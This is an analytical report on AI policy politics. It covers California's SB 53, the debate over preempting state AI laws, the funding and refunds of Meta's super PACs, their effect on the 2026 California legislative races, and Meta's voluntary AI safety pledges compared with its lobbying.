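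The argument against a patchwork of state laws supports a single federal standard much better than it supports having none. Preemption with a federal standard would replace several sets of duties with one. A moratorium, which bars states from regulating AI for some years, could remove the state duties without replacing them. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reports that Congress was considering a moratorium again in September 2025, when the California legislature sent SB 53 to Newsom.

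So far the patchwork of state frontier safety laws is fairly small. MultiState counted 1,093 AI bills across the fifty states in the 2025 sessions, but these covered every aspect of AI, and most bills never become law. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are nearly the same, and a developer can meet both laws' incident-reporting deadlines by following the shorter one. New York also requires registration and fees, which probably add little cost for a large developer.

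The argument was stronger in June 2025, when New York's legislature had just voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and California had no such plan. It could become stronger again, because New York's regulator can write further rules, Illinois has its own law, and California announced in November 2026 that it would work on mandatory standards. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reported just before the election that tech companies wanted to push back against a growing volume of state rules. For frontier models, that worry is reasonable, but it is more about where the laws are heading than about a burden the companies already carry.

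Supporters of the state laws reply that Congress has passed nothing to take their place. Newsom made this point when he signed SB 53, citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". In March 2026, CalMatters reported continued gridlock in Congress, and by late 2026 there was still no federal substitute. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a president can't repeal a state law by order.

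Anthropic accepted the patchwork argument but still supported SB 53. In its letter of support, also reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis, it agreed that frontier safety was "ideally addressed at the federal level" but wrote that AI would keep advancing without a consensus in Washington. A company that wants a federal standard could support state laws until one exists, as Anthropic did, or oppose them in the hope that Congress will act. Opposing them leaves the public with only voluntary commitments for as long as Congress fails to agree, and a company that dislikes regulation may be in no hurry for Congress to succeed.

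SB 53 partly addresses the industry's concern. It prevents California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier models. It also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict. In a statement quoted by Lima-Strong, OpenAI praised the law for creating a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". If Congress passed a strict enough reporting rule, a company could follow that one rule in California without preemption, which it would need only if the federal rule were weaker.

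## What the filings show about Meta's super PACs

Meta spent little on elections before 2025. It made small donations through a corporate political action committee and gave to presidential inaugurations, while its executives supported candidates as individuals, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Begins $65 Million Election Push To Advance AI Agenda* (2026). Between July and December 2025, Meta put $70 million into three committees. It created two of them, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), which works in other states. The third, California Leads, also takes money from Google.

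The two California committees report to the state, while ATEP files with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Calculating a total requires combining both sets of records, and it is easy to count the same dollars twice.

### Meta California

CalMatters found that Meta transferred $20 million to Meta California in July 2025. The Times dated the same transfer to August. When Meta announced the committee on 26 August, it promised tens of millions of dollars but gave no exact figure, according to Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* (2025). State law requires a committee's name to disclose the company that sponsors it, which is why the committee's full name is "Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California".

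The committee's principal officers are Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, both vice presidents of public policy at Meta, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. The people in charge of Meta's election money therefore also handle its relations with governments. Rice said the committee would back "candidates regardless of party who recognize California's vital role in AI development" and who support policies that keep the state a leader in the technology industry.

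Meta's stated priorities went beyond AI. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* listed them as AI progress, parents' control over their children's use of technology, and American leadership in technology. The priority on parents' control matches Meta's campaign to make app stores responsible for checking ages. By early 2026, Meta was telling CalMatters that the money would help elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry", and it did not mention AI. Meta did not name SB 53 or any other bill in any of these statements.

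### A super PAC with one donor

Companies often give to super PACs, but they rarely create their own. *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a few precedents. Airbnb set up a super PAC for New York City's 2025 mayoral election, and Uber has several, including one in California. Neither company has as many direct competitors as Meta has in AI, and both are far less wealthy.

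As the sole donor to its committee, Meta doesn't have to compromise, while Leading the Future has to satisfy donors with different businesses, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, told Nguyen that Meta could invite partners into its committee but would lose control. That control could matter a lot to a company that releases open weights, since a coalition of closed developers might accept a rule that hurt only open ones.

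Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls the company through shares that carry extra votes. Rick Hasen, a professor of election law at UCLA, called Meta California "essentially a way for [Zuckerberg] to spend the company's money on his political choices". Elon Musk spent over $235 million of his own money on Republican candidates in 2024, whereas the money in Meta California belongs to Meta's shareholders. Shareholders who dislike how the committee spends it can complain or sell their shares, but they can't outvote Zuckerberg.

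Meta says that its executives' personal political preferences do not influence its contributions. Its head of global policy oversees political spending, and a board committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees its contribution policy. These procedures may well keep Zuckerberg out of individual decisions, but they can't make the company independent of him on a question as large as whether to have a super PAC. Hasen was sure that the super PAC would not exist if Zuckerberg had opposed it.

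California's November 2026 ballot was a partial test of whether Zuckerberg would use the committee for personal ends, because Proposition 40 proposed a one-time tax on billionaires that would have applied to him. Barrett (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg strikes deal with Meta's board to stay in California* that Meta's board had agreed to create non-voting stock that could help him pay the tax if he stayed for eight years. Selling non-voting shares would presumably let him raise the cash without giving up control.

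Neither Meta nor Meta California appears on the FPPC's lists of donors to the committees against Proposition 40, as updated on 18 November 2026. Those committees got most of their $170 million from another committee, Building a Better California, whose top donors are Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor John Doerr. The lists contain no evidence that Zuckerberg used Meta's money to fight a measure that would raise his own taxes, though a smaller gift from Meta to Building a Better California would not appear on them.

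### The dates beside those of SB 53

| Date | SB 53 | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|
| **June–July 2025** | Newsom's experts report; Wiener adds a duty to publish safety plans | Meta moves $20 million to Meta California in July |
| **Late August 2025** | Wiener negotiates with the bill's industry opponents | Meta announces Meta California on 26 August |
| **September 2025** | The legislature passes a weaker bill; Newsom signs it on 29 September | Meta announces ATEP on 23 September and gives it $45 million the next day |
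| **December 2025** | | Meta gives $5 million to California Leads |
| **January 2026** | The law takes effect on 1 January | |
| **July–August 2026** | | ATEP and Meta California return $25 million to Meta |

Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight, told Nguyen that the August announcement was "designed for maximum intimidation". Legislators were about to cast their final votes of the year, and Newsom would then have a month to sign or veto the bills they passed. Leading the Future had announced itself at almost the same time. In Haworth's view, politicians fear that a company with hundreds of millions of dollars will help an opponent win, not that it will run advertisements praising Facebook.

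The threat of super PAC spending can influence legislators before anyone spends the money. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favours regulating AI, told CalMatters that a large war chest has a chilling effect even on legislators whom nobody has targeted. SB 53 became weaker in the weeks around the announcement, but Wiener was already negotiating with trade groups over the same provisions, and nobody has identified a legislator who changed position because of Meta California.

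The election calendar explains the timing about as well as SB 53 does. California's primary was in June 2026, and a new committee needs time to hire consultants, commission polls and choose candidates to support. Any newcomers it helped elect that year would have taken office too late to vote on SB 53. The legislature was also considering more than 50 AI bills in 2025, so Meta had plenty of reasons besides SB 53 to want a friendlier legislature.

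The dates show that Meta was building an election fund while SB 53 was pending, and that legislators knew about the fund before they voted. They are weak evidence that Meta created the fund because of SB 53. ATEP launched only six days before Newsom signed the bill, but its launch is harder to connect with the bill because ATEP was for races in other states.

### ATEP and its two partisan committees

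Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) reported that Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would run ATEP, which would support state candidates from both parties. IRS filings collected in ProPublica's *California* record Meta's $45 million contribution to ATEP on 24 September 2025. ProPublica groups ATEP with Californian organisations because its address is in Sausalito, but the address does not show where it campaigns. ATEP passes money to two other committees, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, which began in Texas and Illinois, according to *Meta Launches $65 Million Campaign Blitz to Reshape State AI Regulation*. Each took in $2.75 million in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the Republican committee spent $1.36 million (ProPublica, *Forge the Future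 Project*) and the Democratic one spent $694,332 (ProPublica, *Making Our Tomorrow*). Meta had three data centers under development in Texas, so its interests there went beyond AI safety bills.

### California Leads

Meta and Google each gave California Leads $5 million in 2025. The only other donor that year was SV Angel, a venture capital firm. The committee ended the year with more than $9.5 million in cash. The Times, citing state records, described its purpose as promoting moderate business policy, not AI. Meta says it supports state candidates through four political organisations, Meta California, ATEP and ATEP's two offshoots, and doesn't include California Leads among them.

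California Leads had only three donors in 2025, so the people running it presumably knew what sort of candidate the donors would like, and that the donors could stop giving. But Google's participation makes the committee poorly suited to pursuing anything Meta wants and Google doesn't, such as lighter duties specifically for open-weight developers.

The FPPC's November 2026 lists include a $100,000 contribution from California Leads to a committee supporting David Penaloza in Assembly District 68, in Orange County. The California Chamber of Commerce's political committee gave $525,000, and a coalition of insurance, energy, education and health care interests gave about $446,000. Penaloza's backers look like a general business alliance in which technology companies were minor contributors.

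Meta and Google, in that order, are listed as the top donors to California Leads on the same lists, but the lists don't include either company's total. If the order reflects size, Meta had given at least as much as Google by then. The $5 million Meta gave in 2025 is therefore the minimum it contributed over the election cycle.

Meta's money also supported candidates through a doctors' group. The FPPC lists Meta first among the top donors to the California Medical Association's independent expenditure committee. That committee gave $75,000 to the effort for Penaloza and $100,000 to the effort for Sara Deen in Assembly District 66, whom a teachers' union also backed. The doctors have their own reasons for choosing candidates, and their money is mixed with Meta's, so it is hard to say what Meta's share paid for.

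### The refunds

Meta took back $25 million from its super PACs in the summer of 2026. ATEP refunded $22 million in two payments in July and August, and Meta California refunded $3 million in August. The New York Times first reported the refunds on 16 October, and *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) summarised the story the next day. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

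ATEP gave back 49 percent of what Meta had put in, while Meta California gave back 15 percent. Meta may have cut less in California because it cared more about that state than about the others, or because it had more commitments there that it couldn't easily drop.

Meta may have received the refunds because the primaries were over. In many legislative districts one party is so dominant that its primary decides the seat, which leaves outside groups with less to spend on afterwards. But Meta could have left the money in the super PACs for the next election. The company was also cutting jobs that year, and it may have decided that the spending was doing its reputation more harm than good. Brockman reportedly cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future as well, so enthusiasm for this kind of spending may have been fading across the industry. The filings contain no evidence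 favouring one of these explanations over the others.

The refund counts a little against the idea that Meta California existed mainly to frighten legislators. They take their last votes of the session in August, so a large balance would have been most useful then. But $3 million was a small part of the fund, and the refund wasn't widely known until October.

### Adding up the money without double counting

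AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) shows that the $65 million in many headlines is the sum of Meta's payments to ATEP and Meta California. After the refunds, $40 million was left. Neither figure includes California Leads.

| Committee | Received from Meta | Returned to Meta | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATEP | $45 million | $22 million | $23 million |
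| Meta California | $20 million | $3 million | $17 million |
| **Subtotal: the "$65 million"** | **$65 million** | **$25 million** | **$40 million** |
| California Leads | At least $5 million | None reported | At least $5 million |
| **All three** | **At least $70 million** | **$25 million** | **At least $45 million** |

Some other sums in the filings are parts of these amounts, and adding them would count the same money again:

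- ATEP's two partisan committees received $5.5 million in early 2026, but ATEP's money had come from Meta's original $45 million. Anastasakos describes Meta's giving as spread across four super PACs, which is correct as long as nobody adds the four budgets together.
- Meta California's payments for candidates and ballot measures came out of its $20 million.
- California Leads' $100,000 for Penaloza came out of a fund that Meta and Google had both paid into, so only part of it was Meta's.

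CalMatters separately counted more than $25 million in contributions from Meta to 44 California committees in 2025. Meta California and California Leads received $25 million of that. The other 42 committees shared the small remainder, which included $150,000 for the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each for 20 sitting legislators from both parties.

The net column shows how much money Meta left with the committees, some of which they may not have spent. Meta left at least $22 million of the $45 million with the two California committees. The refunds raised California's share of Meta's election money from about 36 percent to 49 percent.

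Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put giving by donors such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz at over $180 million before the midterms. Meta stood out more for running its own committees and focusing them on races for state office than for the amount it spent.

### What Meta California bought

The largest traceable expenditure was about $1.2 million, in two payments, to support Xavier Becerra, the former US health secretary who became the Democratic nominee for governor. *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*, a release from the rival Democratic campaign Steyer for Governor, reported a cheque for $950,000. The campaign's *Steyer Highlights Special Interests Buying Becerra and Keeping Costs High* reported another for $245,000. The total of $1,195,000 matches the Times' figure.

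The Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* dated the smaller payment to late May and attributed it to Meta, while the Times attributed the whole amount to Meta's California group. The two reports almost certainly describe the same payments. The Examiner also reported that the money went to an existing committee supporting Becerra, to which Uber had given $1 million a week earlier, so Meta California was contributing to another group's campaign for him.

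Meta California also gave $602,000 to support Proposition 1, a bond measure to pay for veterans' and affordable housing. FPPC lists it sixth among donors to the measure's main committee, behind two carpenters' union committees, Airbnb, Building a Better California and Californians for Affordable Homes, another committee supporting the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic gave $500,000 each. Hasen had pointed out in 2025 that Meta could use its super PAC for causes other than candidates who favour AI, as it did here. Housing costs matter to any large employer in the Bay Area, and the gift may also have earned Meta some goodwill among Democrats and unions.

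Together the two items come to $1.8 million, about a tenth of the $17 million that Meta California kept. The FPPC's lists don't account for the other $15.2 million because they cover only committees that were formed for one candidate or measure and raised at least $1 million, and they show only the ten largest donors to each. If Meta California bought its own advertisements or mailings for an Assembly candidate, or gave to a smaller committee, the spending would appear in its itemised reports to the Secretary of State, not on these lists. The $15.2 million therefore includes whatever it spent on legislative races, along with any money still in the bank.

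Nguyen suggested that Meta might use the committee against its competitors by attacking pro-AI candidates who favoured rules that helped other companies. The traceable payments don't appear to target competitors. Meta gave to the same housing campaign as OpenAI and Anthropic, and both Meta and Google funded California Leads.

### How much of it concerned AI

Meta said at the outset that Meta California was for candidates who supported AI, so all of the committee's spending on candidates has at least a general connection to AI. It is much harder to connect the spending to a particular AI policy. Proposition 1 has no such connection, California Leads had a general business purpose, and the Penaloza committee called itself "Focused on Affordability".

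The money for Becerra is the most plausible case. Tom Steyer, one of his opponents in the primary, wanted to tax AI, spend the revenue on California's workers and regulate data centers. Steyer for Governor's *Chevron, Meta, PG&E* presented Meta's support for Becerra as opposition to those plans. Steyer's campaign had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable because Meta is investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and data centers, and a new tax or building restrictions could cost it far more than $1.2 million.

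Steyer's campaign also said that Becerra had given a "rambling non-answer" when asked about AI and data centers in a debate. If that description is fair, Meta can't have been rewarding him for a clear position on AI. Meta more likely gave money to stop Steyer, though its reasons could have been unrelated to AI. Steyer said that corporations and special interests had spent $53 million against him. The electricity company PG&E had spent $13.5 million as of an earlier tally. Meta's contribution was about 2 percent of the $53 million. Chevron, McDonald's and the dialysis company DaVita also contributed.

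Even Steyer described the dispute as being about taxes, data centers and jobs. None of the releases connects Meta's money with catastrophic risk, safety frameworks or open weights, which were the subjects of SB 1047 and SB 53. The payments for Becerra are modest evidence that Meta was trying to avoid costly AI policies, but very little evidence that it was trying to weaken frontier safety law.

The filings also don't show whether the advertisements mentioned AI, because they record only payments. The payments suggest that the advertisements were seldom about AI. Meta's money for Becerra and for Proposition 1 went to committees with many other donors. A ride-hailing company or a carpenters' union has no reason to pay for an advertisement about AI regulation, and one wouldn't help a housing campaign.

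Leading the Future planned from the start to run advertisements on matters such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant leaving AI out altogether, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method successfully two years earlier. Meta has no part in Leading the Future, so this isn't evidence of what Meta's advertisements said, but it does show that an AI company can sensibly pay for advertisements that never mention AI. An advertisement only has to help the candidate win, and voters may care far more about other issues, such as rent, than about AI.

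Critics object that voters then don't learn what the donor wants. California's naming rule helps when Meta California buys advertisements itself, because the committee's name includes Meta's. The rule is less useful when the money passes through other committees. The full name of the committee supporting Penaloza describes a coalition of employers and of insurance, energy, education and health care providers. It doesn't mention technology companies, although California Leads was its third-largest donor. To find Meta and Google, a voter would have had to look up the committee's donors and then the donors to California Leads.

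## The 2026 California results and what they say about the spending

Most of the candidates backed by technology companies and investors in the 2026 California legislative races won. Wolffe counted at least nine business-backed Democrats among the winners, after Silicon Valley donors had spent at least $50 million, much of it to help moderates beat union-backed progressives. Much of this spending came from two committees, Grow California ($24 million) and California Leads ($17 million), which together accounted for 30 percent of all independent expenditures on legislative races. Grow California's main funders are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper.

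Meta is known to have given California Leads $5 million, less than a third of what the committee spent.

### How candidates with Meta's support did

Meta California supported Xavier Becerra's run for governor with about $1.2 million. Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton took the top two places in the June primary and advanced to November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California 2026 Primary Election Results*. That eliminated Tom Steyer, who wanted to tax AI, so Meta probably got the result it wanted. But many other donors were pushing for the same result, and part of Meta's money arrived only in late May, when some people had already voted by mail. The November election was an even poorer test of Meta's influence, because California hasn't elected a Republican governor since 2006.

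Mark Pulido won Assembly District 67 with help from California Leads. Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember, won an Assembly seat with support from a Meta-funded committee. *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (Wolffe, 2026) does not name the committee, which could be either Meta California or California Leads. Calculating a win rate for Meta California alone would require matching its itemised reports with the certified results.

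California Leads also backed several Republicans who lost. Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis lost their seats, and Ed Musgrove lost a race for a Senate seat in San Diego, according to Holtzclaw (2026), in *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off*, a local edition of Wolffe's report. Nathan Click, a strategist for the committee, said it was proud of its winners and promised to continue in 2028, but he wouldn't comment on the defeats. Democrats did well across the country that year, and whatever California Leads spent on these three did not overcome the swing. Its choice of candidates suggests that it cared more about their attitudes to business than their party.

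In Senate District 10, Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilmember, eliminated two rivals in the primary with $3.41 million in support from tech committees and investors. That figure comes from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of such spending, and doesn't separate Meta's money from anyone else's.

### Assembly District 67

District 67 stretches from Cerritos to Anaheim, and its seat was open because Sharon Quirk-Silva was leaving the Assembly, as Voice of OC (2026) reported. In California's primaries, all candidates run on one ballot and the top two advance, whatever their party. Paulo Morales, a Republican, took one place, so the Democrats were competing for the other.

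Ada Briceño, a former hotel worker who became co-president of the union Unite Here Local 11, had endorsements from the California Democratic Party, the Working Families Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April, her campaign's own polling showed her solidly ahead of Pulido, a Cerritos councilmember. Interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño between 9 April and the primary on 2 June, or about $170,000 a day. This was fifteen times the $600,000 that Pulido's own campaign spent. Two local cardrooms (licensed gambling clubs) spent $500,000 to support Briceño.

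Zermeño (2026), in *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature*, an opinion piece by a critic of the donors, lists the largest sums. Grow California spent $2.6 million supporting Pulido and $1.5 million opposing Briceño, while California Leads and Airbnb each spent $1.2 million supporting Pulido. Just after the primary, Greene (2026), in *Tech Billionaires Have Poured Historic Sums Into California Races*, had reported a much lower figure for California Leads' support, almost $250,000, perhaps because some spending hadn't yet appeared in the records.

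If Meta paid for half of what California Leads spent there, its share was about $600,000 by Zermeño's figure or $120,000 by Greene's. Either way, Meta supplied less than 7 percent of the $9.2 million through that committee. The other donors also had their own reasons to spend. Airbnb had faced opposition in Anaheim from residents who disliked short-term rentals, and Briceño's union represents hotel workers.

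Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido got through the primary "because of the $10 million that was spent against me". Her figure is roughly right if it includes Pulido's own campaign, but most of the money promoted him rather than attacking her. Hews (2026) reported that by 29 May outside groups had spent about $5 million supporting Pulido and nearly $3 million opposing Briceño, plus about $325,000 opposing Ali Taj, a former mayor of Artesia. Pulido's campaign did not respond to Wolffe's questions.

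Briceño's account is plausible. She was apparently ahead, one side then spent an extraordinary amount, and she lost. But a campaign's internal poll is weak evidence, since campaigns tend to publicize their good polls and many voters in an Assembly race haven't chosen anyone by April. Pulido might have gained on her without the spending as voters started paying attention. Her margin of defeat in the official count also matters, because the advertising would have needed a much larger effect to keep her out of second place by ten points than by one.

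### Assembly District 12, where other donors lost

The most expensive known loss for tech donors in a legislative race had little to do with Meta. In Assembly District 12, in Marin and Sonoma counties, Jackie Elward, a progressive councilmember from Rohnert Park, beat Eric Lucan, a Marin County supervisor and fellow Democrat. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* reported that a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million backing Lucan.

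This was evidently Grow California. CPA Practice Advisor's *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics* reports that the committee spent roughly $300,000 supporting Lucan and nearly $750,000 opposing Elward in the primary, so most of the $4 million was probably spent after June. The FPPC lists $1,575,000 from the top contributors to committees supporting Elward.

Elward had five months after the primary to make the money an issue, and she told KQED that billionaires should have no say in the race. Briceño had less than eight weeks between the start of the spending and the vote that ended her campaign. That difference may explain the two results, but so might differences between the candidates or districts. Elward's win doesn't prove that the spending had no effect, because Lucan might have lost by more without it.

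### Why a high win rate is weak evidence

Political analysts told KQED that the tech super PACs mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. A Democrat's victory there in November is almost no evidence that the money made a difference. The primary, where Democrats compete with each other, is a better test of the spending's effect.

Donors also have good reasons to support likely winners. If a committee picks ten candidates who each have an 80 percent chance of winning, the chance that at least nine of them win is more than one in three, even if the committee's advertising has no effect. In the governor's race, some donors shifted to a more successful candidate. San Jose mayor Matt Mahan was the tech industry's favourite, but he finished sixth in the primary, and many of his biggest supporters then moved to Becerra, the Washington Examiner reported. Netflix's executive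 chairman, Reed Hastings, had already given to both men before the vote.

Mahan's defeat also shows that tech donors can lose badly. His campaign took in more than $13 million in direct contributions, and outside groups spent more than $21 million on his behalf, according to Firstenberg's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*. Dan Schnur, a political commentator, told ABC7 News in *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* that tech donors had put a lot of money into two campaigns "that were not going well anyway". Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told Greene that candidates with tech money still have to build a record and become known.

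But spending in a governor's race is very different from spending in an Assembly primary. Mahan's $34 million comes to about $425,000 for each of the state's 80 Assembly districts, less than a twentieth of what outside groups spent in District 67. Voters also hear about candidates for governor from the news, whereas many know almost nothing about Assembly candidates until the first mailer arrives.

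### What research on campaign spending adds

Political scientists have struggled with the same problem for decades, because strong candidates attract money and would have done well without it. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House*, Steven Levitt (1994) partly avoided this problem by studying pairs of candidates who ran against each other more than once. The candidates' talents and the district's leanings stay roughly constant between contests, so he could compare the change in spending with the change in votes. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than about a third of a percentage point. For challengers, this was about a tenth of what earlier studies had found.

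That is a small effect per dollar, but outside groups spent $9.2 million in District 67. That is worth around $3.6 million in 1990 prices, which at Levitt's upper rate would move the vote by about 12 points. The true effect was almost certainly smaller, because later mailers to the same voter do less than the first, and Levitt studied contests between parties rather than within one. Still, his result doesn't rule out Briceño's explanation.

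Experiments give a cleaner test because researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 such experiments and estimated that the average effect of contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow a party label.

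This fits much of what happened in 2026. Strickland and Wallis were Republicans running in a good year for Democrats, the kind of race where persuasion seems to work least. Pulido and Briceño were two Democrats in a primary, where persuasion has a better chance of working. District 12 fits less well, because voters there were also choosing between two Democrats, but the side with more outside money lost.

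To show convincingly that the spending affected the 2026 results, a study would have to cover every candidate the committees supported, including the losers. It would need to compare them with similar moderate Democrats running for similar open seats without much tech money, using independent polls taken before and after the advertising began. Even then, it could probably estimate only the tech donors' combined effect, because no method can reliably show which donor changed a voter's mind when Meta, Google, Airbnb and Larsen pay for messages supporting the same candidate in the same weeks.

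### AI regulation and the winners

Candidates whom the tech committees opposed took the clearest positions on AI. Firstenberg, who is critical of the tech donors, reported that Briceño and Jessie Lopez, who ran against the tech-backed David Penaloza in District 68, called for regulating AI. Firstenberg also reported that the committees' messages to voters avoided the subject. This is consistent with donors wanting to keep the legislature from regulating AI. But both women also had strong union ties, which would have put them at odds with business donors on many other issues, such as wages, housing and taxes.

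Coverage of the winners' campaigns included little about any positions the candidates took on frontier AI. Newly elected members don't take office until 7 December 2026, so nobody can yet link a vote on a frontier AI bill to the 2026 spending.

The first opportunity may come in 2027, if the state's plans for mandatory standards lead to a bill. A vote against it by Pulido would not be enough to show that the spending had an effect, because Briceño might have voted the same way. The best available guide to how Briceño would have voted would be the votes of members from similar districts who had no tech support. Researchers would also have to look beyond floor votes, because California's appropriations committees can hold a bill back without recording how each member voted on it.

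Support from tech donors is also an unreliable guide to a politician's views on AI safety. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, ran for Congress in 2026. Greene reported that he had the support of Abundant Future, a super PAC that took money from Larsen and from Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan. Tan told ABC7 News that voters wanted candidates who favoured housing, public safety and education, and he counted Wiener's primary result among the centre's victories. Y Combinator had fought SB 1047, but Tan evidently cared enough about other issues to support Wiener anyway.

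### Whether the industry is buying the legislature

Johnson and Kimelman reported that critics accuse tech companies of trying to buy the legislature, while the industry says it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. Shortly before the election, the reporters found that tech interests had supplied at least 20 percent of contributions to outside groups spending on legislative races and had at least partly funded five of the ten biggest spenders. Outside spending on those races had passed $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022.

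There is evidence for the industry's reply that other interest groups could equally be accused of buying the legislature. In 2026 the California Teachers Association's political committee gave more than $60 million to support Proposition 3, a tax measure for schools and health care, according to the FPPC. The California Dental Association's committee gave $831,000 to help one Assembly candidate, Sara Deen, more than eight times what California Leads gave the committee supporting Penaloza.

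Critics answer that tech donors spend far more than their opponents in the races they choose. Zermeño told Times of San Diego that where billionaires get heavily involved, they outspend the labour and community side "by four times, six times". The gap in District 67 was even wider. But in District 68, the FPPC lists $2,455,000 from unions and their allies for the committee supporting Lopez, more than twice the $1,146,000 for the one supporting Penaloza. Those figures exclude Grow California's direct spending on Penaloza, so the actual gap was smaller. Critics are right that unions can't match the tech donors everywhere, but unions sometimes come close or outspend them.

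"Buying" usually implies that a legislator votes differently in return for money, and research offers limited evidence that this happens. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. Those contributions were capped, though, and a legislator may respond more to a donor who can spend millions on the next primary.

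Donors can also gain influence without any bargain, by helping elect people who already agree with them or by becoming familiar to everyone in office. Kousser told Greene that tech firms are "at the table for every negotiation in state politics", and that losing one or two races doesn't change this. If Pulido is less inclined to regulate AI than Briceño was, Meta is better off with him even if he owes it nothing.

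## Meta's safety commitments compared with its conduct

Critics of Meta's lobbying and election spending often also say that the company promises to guard against catastrophes from its models but works against laws that would hold it to those promises. Meta has made many such promises, some before any of the state bills existed.

### What Meta signed and what it declined

In July 2023, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have staff and outside experts test their models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish each model's abilities and limits. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

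At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a month before Rob Sherman's letter against SB 1047, Meta and 15 other companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Meta published its framework on 3 February. The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release a "refreshing concession", but pointed out that Meta had already committed to publishing its thresholds.

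Meta's most recent pledge, an accord that President Trump announced on 29 September 2026, was partly Mark Zuckerberg's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had around the time of a White House state dinner. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he then drafted the text, and that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, with internal and external reviews. Zuckerberg said that company boards would independently review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to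 voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

The accord includes outside audits, which Meta's chief executive promoted but no state could enforce. A year earlier, Senator Wiener had dropped outside auditing from SB 53 while negotiating with the industry.

Meta has also declined to sign two voluntary texts, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on the code in July 2025. He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. He also warned it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

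The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's binding duties. Meta refused the code but is still bound by those duties, and must show compliance some other way. Releasing its most powerful models openly would not have exempted them either, because the Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

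Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty may have been sincere, since the code also covers copyright and transparency. But Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta could have done the same. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* calls the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI the closest existing legislation to SB 53. Meta called SB 53 a positive step two months after refusing to sign the code. The code is much more detailed than SB 53, which may explain Meta's different responses.

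OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, but Meta, Google and the US government did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call commits signatories to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The testing commitment adds little to what Zuckerberg had already offered in Washington, so Meta may simply have preferred the accord he had helped to write.

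### How the framework works

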